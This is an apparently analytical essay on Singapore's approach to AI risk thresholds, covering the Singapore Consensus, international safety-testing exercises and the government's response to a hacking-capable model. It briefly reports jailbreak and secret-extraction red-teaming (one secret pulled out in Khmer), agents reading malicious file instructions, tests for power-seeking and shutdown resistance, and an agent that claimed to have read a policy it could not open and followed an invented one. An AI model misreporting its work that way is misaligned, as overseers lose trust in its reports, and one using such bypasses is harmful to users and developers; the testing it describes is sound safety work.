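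The Singapore Consensus calls for red lines that people can apply in practice. "AI must never escape human control" would be useless as a red line because a tester could not check it until it was too late. A more practical rule, invented here as an example, might require a developer to suspend internal use of a model if the model, given $1,000 and ordinary internet access, can copy itself to a rented computer and keep running for a week. Two testers could run that experiment and compare their results, though they might still disagree about whether $1,000 and a week were the right limits.

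Casper and Mindermann do not propose any such red line. They refer readers to their sections on loss-of-control risk and on highly capable systems, which discuss tests and methods of oversight.

The Singapore Consensus also calls for red lines for AI that speeds up AI research so much that society cannot manage the results. Researchers do not yet have good ways to measure how much of human researchers' work AI has taken over, or whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capabilities research. Four months later, Anthropic determined that it had met the AI-research threshold it had written for itself. An agreed measure would have made it easier for outsiders to judge that decision.

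### Useful, agreed and promised

A consensus on thresholds among scientists in Singapore could mean that they agreed thresholds are useful, agreed where the thresholds should be, or promised to act when a model crosses one.

Both editions support the claim that thresholds are useful, the second more strongly. This support needs a small qualification, because the contributors did not vote on each sentence, and Casper and Mindermann say that not all of them agreed on how to rank the priorities. Still, more than 100 people had the chance to comment on each edition, and thresholds were prominent in both.

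The Singapore Consensus lists "agreed risk thresholds" as a priority, which suggests that there was no agreement on them yet. Under the 2026 wording, thresholds would show when a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk "in a certain use case", so researchers may need several thresholds for one capability.

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus contains a promise to act. Both cite the EU's AI Act and the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as cases where a risk assessment affects whether a developer may release a model. Those duties and promises already existed, and contributing to the Consensus did not extend them to anyone else. For instance, an Alibaba employee contributed in 2026, although the Future of Life Institute had listed no safety framework for Alibaba Cloud in November 2025.

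Casper and Mindermann exclude research on AI policy from the scope of the Singapore Consensus. They open its section for policymakers by calling the Consensus "not a policy document". That section groups the research under headings such as cyber misuse and child safety. Its stated purpose is to inform research funding, standards and international coordination, and it does not recommend specific laws to governments.

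MDDI can therefore fairly cite the Consensus as evidence that scientists have not settled what levels thresholds should be set at, but not as evidence that they think thresholds are a bad idea or that governments should wait before using them.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 edition comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Casper and Mindermann present it as an exploratory survey of what companies and governments already do, organised under ten principles:

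| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Make it possible to tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| Auditability | Keep records from which people can reconstruct its actions |
| Validated deployment | Match testing and release conditions to its autonomy and setting |
| Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
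| Multi-agent stability | Prevent failures that spread between agents |
| Runtime assurance | Check that it still behaves as it did when approved |
| Interruptibility | Let people pause, redirect, stop or reverse it |
| Legibility | Make its decisions understandable |
| Human oversight | Require human decisions at defined points |

Several of the principles involve thresholds. Under validated deployment, the company deploying an agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it. Under interruptibility, the company decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. In an IBM framework's "containment ladder", for example, the system first slows down the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down permanently. Amazon Web Services describes agents that automatically lose some autonomy when the system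 detects a security problem.

These are real if-then rules, but the companies set the thresholds, as they do under Singapore's agentic framework. The same objection therefore applies when the people at risk have no connection to the company.

The companion report does assign one useful task to model developers. Under the principle of traceable identity, they should supply information about a model's capabilities that others can verify, and announce material changes, such as a capability upgrade, so that others can recheck the agent's identity and credentials. In the earlier example, the shop whose refund agent gets a new model that is far better at hacking would at least learn about the upgrade. However, the principle includes no threshold for how large an upgrade would make the model unsuitable.

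#### When a threshold is too low

In its section on human oversight, the Singapore Consensus warns that if thresholds are so cautious that an agent asks for approval before every small action, people get used to clicking "yes" and stop reading the requests. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity identified this approval fatigue as a weakness, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this fatigue.

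Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. These users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. That may work well for an ordinary coding task but badly for an irreversible payment.

#### Singapore's place in the survey

Casper and Mindermann cite guidance from IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore alongside texts from the EU, the United States and China. This gives Singapore influence even though it makes few advanced models, since foreign companies may adopt practices it helped to write down. In one place, however, they incorrectly describe IMDA's agentic framework, which is voluntary, as "mandating" checks after deployment.

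The companion report also leaves out the danger closest to the main report's red lines, which is an agent that works exactly as built and pursues the wrong goal effectively. Its controls deal with agents that are misused, malfunctioning or under an attacker's control.

### Whether a research agenda postpones commitments

A critic could argue that research on thresholds helps governments and companies put off harder decisions. The research never has to end, because each generation of models raises new questions, and the delay looks more responsible when everyone takes the research seriously. A minister can host a scientific meeting, endorse its priorities and tell Parliament that the science is still developing. A company can send a researcher and go on releasing models as before.

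The criticism is partly justified in Singapore's case. IMDA helped organise the meetings and write both editions. MDDI's reply to Alex Yeo came in the same month as the revised edition and mentioned no threshold for models.

But the contributors fairly clearly rejected this use of their work. Casper and Mindermann write that better methods are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers adopt good practice. They conclude that scientific progress is not sufficient for managing risk, "or even the main bottleneck". They point out that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives were too weak to prevent them.

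This is hard to reconcile with an argument for waiting until tests mature, because better tests alone will not make companies act if they ignore safeguards that already work.

#### Where the science is already good enough

Image abuse is the clearest case. When Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory filters and watermarks in February 2026, MDDI cited immature standards and technical solutions.

Five months later, Casper and Mindermann described the science of child safety and image-based abuse as "comparatively mature". They wrote that the main constraints were standardisation, adoption and developing safeguards that users cannot easily remove. They said standardisation and adoption were also the main barriers for watermarks and tools that detect AI-generated images.

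MDDI was partly right. People can remove watermarks, and nobody has a reliable way to stop someone from modifying an open model to produce abusive images. Its answer also included standards. But a government can speed up standardisation and adoption by requiring them, at least from companies that offer image tools in its market, and more laboratory research would help less with either.

The same argument does not fully apply to biological weapons or loss of control, where the tests are weak. Even there, both editions discuss what the International AI Safety Report calls an evidence dilemma, in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective but waiting for clear evidence can be dangerous. Tegmark and colleagues warned that waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". They proposed more transparency and earlier risk assessment, which are more modest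 steps than a binding threshold and which a government could take sooner.

#### Scientists and governments waiting for each other

Casper and Mindermann write that while policymakers often say they need scientists' help, scientists also need help from governments, especially through rules or systems that get frontier developers to report more about their models. Without that information, outside researchers cannot easily work out which thresholds make sense.

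If MDDI waits for researchers to produce mature tests, and researchers wait for governments to obtain the information they need, neither will make much progress. The EU and California have started to address this problem with disclosure rules, whereas Singapore has only asked the major technology firms for transparency.

### What followed from the meetings

The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the aims of its first edition as improving the understanding of risk management, helping scientists and policymakers talk to each other, and spurring international research collaboration. The report was also meant to be a living document, and it was revised in 2026.

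In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's website, IMDA officials fairly describe the Consensus as a research roadmap and a common language for international cooperation, including within Southeast Asia. They also say that the roadmap ensures that local systems follow international best practice, which is too strong, since a list of open research questions cannot control how anyone builds a product. IMDA helped to produce the report, so its officials' favourable assessment is weak evidence of the report's value.

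In the Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that risk assessments determine whether risks cross thresholds that demand specific action. The officials' summary leaves out the thresholds and says that assessments determine whether risks "demand specific action". The officials probably only meant to shorten the sentence, but their version describes MDDI's approach better than the original does. Under that approach, someone looks at a risk and decides whether to act, without having specified beforehand what level of risk would require action.

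Neither edition allocates money, names a funder for any priority or assigns a project to a laboratory. Casper and Mindermann hope their priorities will inform research funding, but governments and companies decide what to fund.

Casper and Mindermann give an example of shared testing. Anthropic made a tool called Petri, in which one AI system builds realistic situations for another and looks for signs of behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Other models score the transcripts, and people review the most worrying ones. Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise, and the UK's AISI used it in its own tests. They do not credit the Singapore meetings with this work. A similar project on thresholds could start small, with several national institutes each proposing a red line for a model that copies itself, testing the same model against all of the proposed lines, and publishing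 where their answers differed.

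## Whether Singapore can test frontier models, and what it did when one alarmed governments

A government that sets a threshold for frontier models needs a way to find out whether a model has crossed it. Singapore AISI has tested several publicly available models since 2024, mostly with institutes abroad. The institutes have learned a lot about testing methods from this work, but Singapore's part has dealt with everyday harms. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with alarming hacking skills, Singapore's government had to judge it from other people's reports.

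### Three institutes and one model

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024, shortly before the international network of safety institutes first met. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect platforms. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the test as a proof of concept. The teams knew that some questions were probably too easy for current models, but their aim was to compare methods.

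On a set of school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team measured 96.4 per cent accuracy, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9. When they shared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After the correction, the Singaporean team's figure rose to 96.2.

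On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 per cent when tested by the American team, 77.5 by Singapore's and 73.3 by Britain's. No bug explained the gap, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions.

If a law had set a limit of 80 on the reading test, the model would have exceeded it when tested in the United States but not in Singapore or Britain. This supports MDDI's reluctance to put scores into law. But the teams closed the gap in maths within two months by exchanging information, and they could probably have narrowed the reading gap by agreeing on how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best performance. A regulator can set that level of effort by rule before the science matures.

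### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore AISI led the second exercise, which the UK's AISI dates to February 2025. Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The participants tested whether the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, worked as well in nine other languages as in English. The languages included Mandarin, Japanese, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu.

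Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a set of 699 prompts in five categories:

- jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules (251 prompts);
- privacy (148);
- intellectual property (100);
- violent crime (100);
- non-violent crime (100).

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore AISI ran them on Moonshot. Another language model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgments.

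On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but on privacy both did worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

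The automated judge was often too lenient. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. They disagreed most often when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model explained what a laboratory would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

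Local law was also a problem. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which score. That is reasonable in an exercise about methods, but it means nobody could use the results to demand a fix from Mistral or Google.

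Multilingual testing also matters for severe risks. A developer's filters might block 99 per cent of weapons questions in English but far fewer in Telugu, and an attacker who speaks only English can use a translation program. In the earlier misuse formula, *b* would be much lower than estimated from the English tests. The exercise did not measure this, because none of its five categories covered chemical or biological weapons. But Singapore AISI now has the methods and partners to run such tests, and they are probably the most useful thing it could offer a developer with a weapons threshold.

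### Agents, and who tested hacking

In the third exercise, on AI agents, Singapore AISI led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the British institute led those on cybersecurity, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

Singapore's part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that required the agent to read a file containing a malicious instruction or to choose between two recipients with the same name. A large closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open one passed 23 per cent.

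These rates include ordinary mistakes as well as dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools wrongly. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One created a fake identity, used it to apply for an American social security number, and described this as an exercise with a fictional character.

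The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models. They used Cybench, the benchmark in Campos and colleagues' fictional threshold, and an easier one called Intercode. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the testers changed. The models attempted each of Intercode's 79 tasks ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the tasks, and the other did so for 45. Trying each task only once would therefore miss much of what the models could do. Anyone setting a threshold based on such a test would have to specify the number of attempts.

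This was the most relevant work in the exercise for setting a capability threshold. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results, but Seah and colleagues do not list Singapore among the contributors to that part. Singapore led the half of the exercise that was less relevant to severe risks, though a small institute cannot do everything and can read the others' findings.

#### The same agents in Singapore and Korea

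Singapore and South Korea then tested agents together on more realistic office work, such as handling refunds and setting up accounts for new employees. Nobody attacked the agents. The testers wanted to know whether they would leak private data while doing an ordinary job. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, 660 runs in all. The results are in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026):

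| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (large, open) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (small, open) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

In one run, an agent could not open the company's data-sharing policy. It reported that it had read the policy, but it made one up and followed that.

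The institutes used the same scenarios and models, but differences in the software they built around the agents were enough to produce large gaps in the results. If a law had required half of all runs to be fully safe, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. But both institutes ranked the three models in the same order. Such tests seem better at comparing models than at judging whether one meets a fixed threshold. Anthropic relied on a comparison when it decided that Opus 5.5 had not crossed CB-2, and a government could do the same by asking whether a new model was much more dangerous than one it already understood.

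### The red-teaming challenge on cultural bias

IMDA has also invited people to look for faults in models by hand. In November 2024 it brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for cultural stereotypes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA ran the event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and told participants to write prompts as ordinary users would.

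IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 successful attempts out of 2,209 that participants submitted. Flattering questions worked especially well. The models tended to give a biased answer when asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, or which Chinese city was the richest. Gender was the most common subject, with 26.1 per cent of the successes. An online round in December, with 308 participants, added another 1,887 successful attempts.

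In the first round, 86.1 per cent of the successes took a single prompt, and 69.4 per cent were in regional languages. Both figures are shares of the successes, so they do not measure how often the models gave biased answers. Participants also had a reason to prefer single prompts, because the scoring rewarded prompts that IMDA could reuse in benchmarks. IMDA notes that the participants' language skills influenced the regional-language share.

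*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a 2025 paper on public red teaming, describes the method as easy for other countries to use. IMDA reports that India was planning a similar exercise.

A second challenge in 2026 had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, who tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English, but got it from the same application immediately in Khmer by asking whether it knew any special words. IMDA staff told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that guardrails that appear robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages.

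The first challenge included one of the most capable models of its time, and the model companies had agreed to take part. Singapore can therefore get some cooperation from a frontier developer, at least when the model is already on sale and the harm being tested for is embarrassing but not catastrophic.

### Agreements with developers

Governments can sometimes examine a model before its release even when no law requires the developer to allow it. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before its release. Singapore worked with the same two institutes on the Llama exercise that month but did not take part in the Claude test.

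Since then Singapore has signed several agreements with developers. IMDA's memorandum of understanding with Microsoft, dated 12 June 2026, comes closest to dealing with access. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two will look for ways to access frontier models for safety and security testing. TechNode Global lists joint research, information sharing, and "a policy framework for trusted access to frontier AI models" as the areas of work. IMDA's deputy chief executive, Kiren Kumar, told Malay Mail (2026) that the work would include "jointly building benchmarks, tools and other evaluation methods".

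A policy framework for trusted access could be valuable because it might settle who may test a model, how early, and whether they can test it without its usual safeguards. But agreeing to develop one does not give IMDA access to any model. Microsoft also has limited power to help, because the leading models on its cloud service belong to other companies. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft, though it has a model of its own, is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

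MDDI signed its agreement with Anthropic on 14 October 2026, the day the company opened its Singapore office. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. That week, Anthropic also held a session with Singapore AISI to train government and civil society experts in evaluating models.

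*Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the agreement did not give Singapore priority access to frontier models before their commercial release. But he said Anthropic would tell governments about worrying incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can". This partly answers K Shanmugam's request for faster information, although Anthropic still decides what is responsible.

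Anthropic also hopes to run its most advanced models on computers in Singapore, but has given no date. This could help local customers that need to keep their data in the country, though it would not let the government see a model any earlier.

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's main financial backers and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC invests to earn a return, and nothing in the reports suggests that its stake gives it any say over releases. Because the state benefits when Anthropic grows, the public has a stronger reason to want independent evidence about Anthropic's models.

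Two other agreements, both from 20 May 2026, are mainly about using AI. Google and MDDI's *Singapore and Google partner to accelerate AI for good* includes joint research on safety benchmarks for different languages and media, and a trial of Google's agents in government work. OpenAI promised more than S$300 million for a laboratory, training and wider access to its tools, according to MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). Neither announcement mentions testing a model before release.

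Singapore could also learn about unreleased models from another government. It signed a memorandum on AI safety with Britain in November 2024 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance*, 2024). But a developer that shares an unreleased model with the British institute might not let it share its findings.

None of these announcements gives Singapore the right to see a model before release, or to delay one.

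### What Singapore did about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers. Some had gone unnoticed for decades. The company gave access only to a limited group of companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) responded within days. Its advisory of 15 April warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time to find a weakness and build an attack "from months to hours", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026). CSA had not yet seen any sign of such misuse. Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in S'pore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model* reports that CSA advised organisations to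 immediately install fixes for all serious flaws, require more than a password to log in, and remove access rights that users did not need.

The advice was sensible, and useful whether or not Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic claimed. But CSA was reacting to news, and its advisory left organisations to decide what to do.

#### The questions of 5 May

Three weeks later, several MPs asked about the model, including Louis Chua, who asked whether the government had access to it. MDDI said the government did not, and that it knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves", it told Parliament. It was relying instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence, and its contacts with AI laboratories and with partners who had access.

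MDDI also played down the importance of Mythos Preview, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable hacking skills and was more widely available, and that open models would probably catch up within months. If so, the lack of access to Mythos Preview was only part of the problem. Singapore AISI could have tested GPT-5.5 and the best open models for the same skills, and repeated the tests as new versions came out, but MDDI did not mention any such tests.

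Saktiandi Supaat asked what early-warning indicators or triggers the government was developing, "if any". MDDI named three activities:

- keeping in close contact with technology companies, to learn early about new capabilities;
- watching for signs that attackers are exploiting particular weaknesses;
- monitoring the points at which attackers could enter Singapore's systems, increasingly with the help of AI.

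These are reasonable ways to notice a danger, but MDDI did not say what findings would trigger government action or what that action would be.

Two other passages in the reply came closer to a rule. In the first, MDDI said that where "credible evidence emerges of a material risk to systems of national consequence", the government works with critical infrastructure operators and advises them to repair and strengthen their systems. This passage sets out a condition and a response, which MDDI presented as existing practice. But the condition is so broad that the government can decide case by case whether it applies, and the response is mostly advice.

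In the second, MDDI said it had not yet seen fully autonomous agents carrying out attacks from start to finish, but that this was "a matter of time". The government expected such an attack and could have announced how it would respond, but did not. The breach of the Australian healthcare database in June was an accident rather than a criminal campaign, but it was similar enough that a prepared response would have been useful when the news came out in September.

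*MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reports that on 5 May CSA wrote to the boards of all owners of critical infrastructure and asked them to review their cyber risks. MAS had already met the heads of the major financial institutions. CSA was also reviewing its standards for critical infrastructure to account for faster attacks. MDDI noted that the Cybersecurity Act lets CSA direct owners to act, so it could, for example, order a power company to repair its software.

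#### When the United States cut off access

On 12 June, the day IMDA signed its agreement with Microsoft, the US government barred foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. On 27 June the US government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Both models became available again on 1 July.

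For nearly three weeks, Singapore AISI could not have tested either model, even as an ordinary customer. Its ability to test publicly available models therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington. Open models do not have this problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy the institute has already downloaded.

The MP Kenneth Tiong asked how Singapore would secure its access in future and, if it did not need the very latest models, how far behind the frontier it could acceptably be. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July that frontier models were helpful for particular purposes, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these made up a small share of demand, and capable models were already available for most purposes. It said export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect access, so Singapore should be "realistic" and work with several providers.

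This is a good answer for a bank that wants a chatbot, because if one company's model disappears, the bank can switch to another that is nearly as good. A tester cannot switch, because testing one model shows little about what another can do. MDDI did not discuss access for safety testing or say how large a lag would be acceptable. The same day, it gave Alex Yeo its three factors for regulation but no threshold, so MPs received neither of the two kinds of threshold they had asked for.

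#### The taskforce

On 14 October IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, with more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. AsiaOne reports that the taskforce will work on responding to attacks faster, strengthening critical systems and sharing intelligence about new methods. The taskforce expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

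The taskforce is a useful addition because telecoms companies see attacks that their customers may miss, but its timetable is slow. In May, MDDI expected open models to match Mythos Preview within months. If MDDI was right, attackers could have such a model well before the guidelines appear. CSA's earlier advice covers part of this gap.

### Whether any step followed a rule set in advance

None of Singapore's steps followed a published rule that specified both a trigger and a response. MPs gave MDDI a clear chance to mention such a rule in May, but it described monitoring instead. The security agencies may have internal rules and would have good reason to keep them secret, but Parliament could not then check whether the government had followed them.

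Anthropic does not seem to have followed such a rule either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks like a matter of judgement. This is fairly good evidence for MDDI's approach, because a developer and a government both reacted sensibly to a dangerous ability without needing a threshold.

But Singapore had time to react only because Anthropic announced what its model could do and held it back. A less careful developer might have released a similar model without warning, and Singapore could have first learned of the danger from an attack. The steps that followed the advisory also came one at a time over six months, while officials worked out what to do.

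Singapore could write a rule for the next case without access to any unreleased model. For example, if a developer or a foreign safety institute reports that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without expert help, owners of critical infrastructure would have to repair serious flaws within three days until CSA decides otherwise. Anthropic's announcement in April would have met that condition, and CSA already has the power to give such an order.

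Hurried repairs under the rule could interrupt services. Owners could reduce this risk by rehearsing the repairs beforehand, which is much easier when they know what CSA will require. A developer that exaggerated its model's capabilities could also trigger the rule unnecessarily, but CSA could make this less likely by waiting for a second source to confirm the claim.
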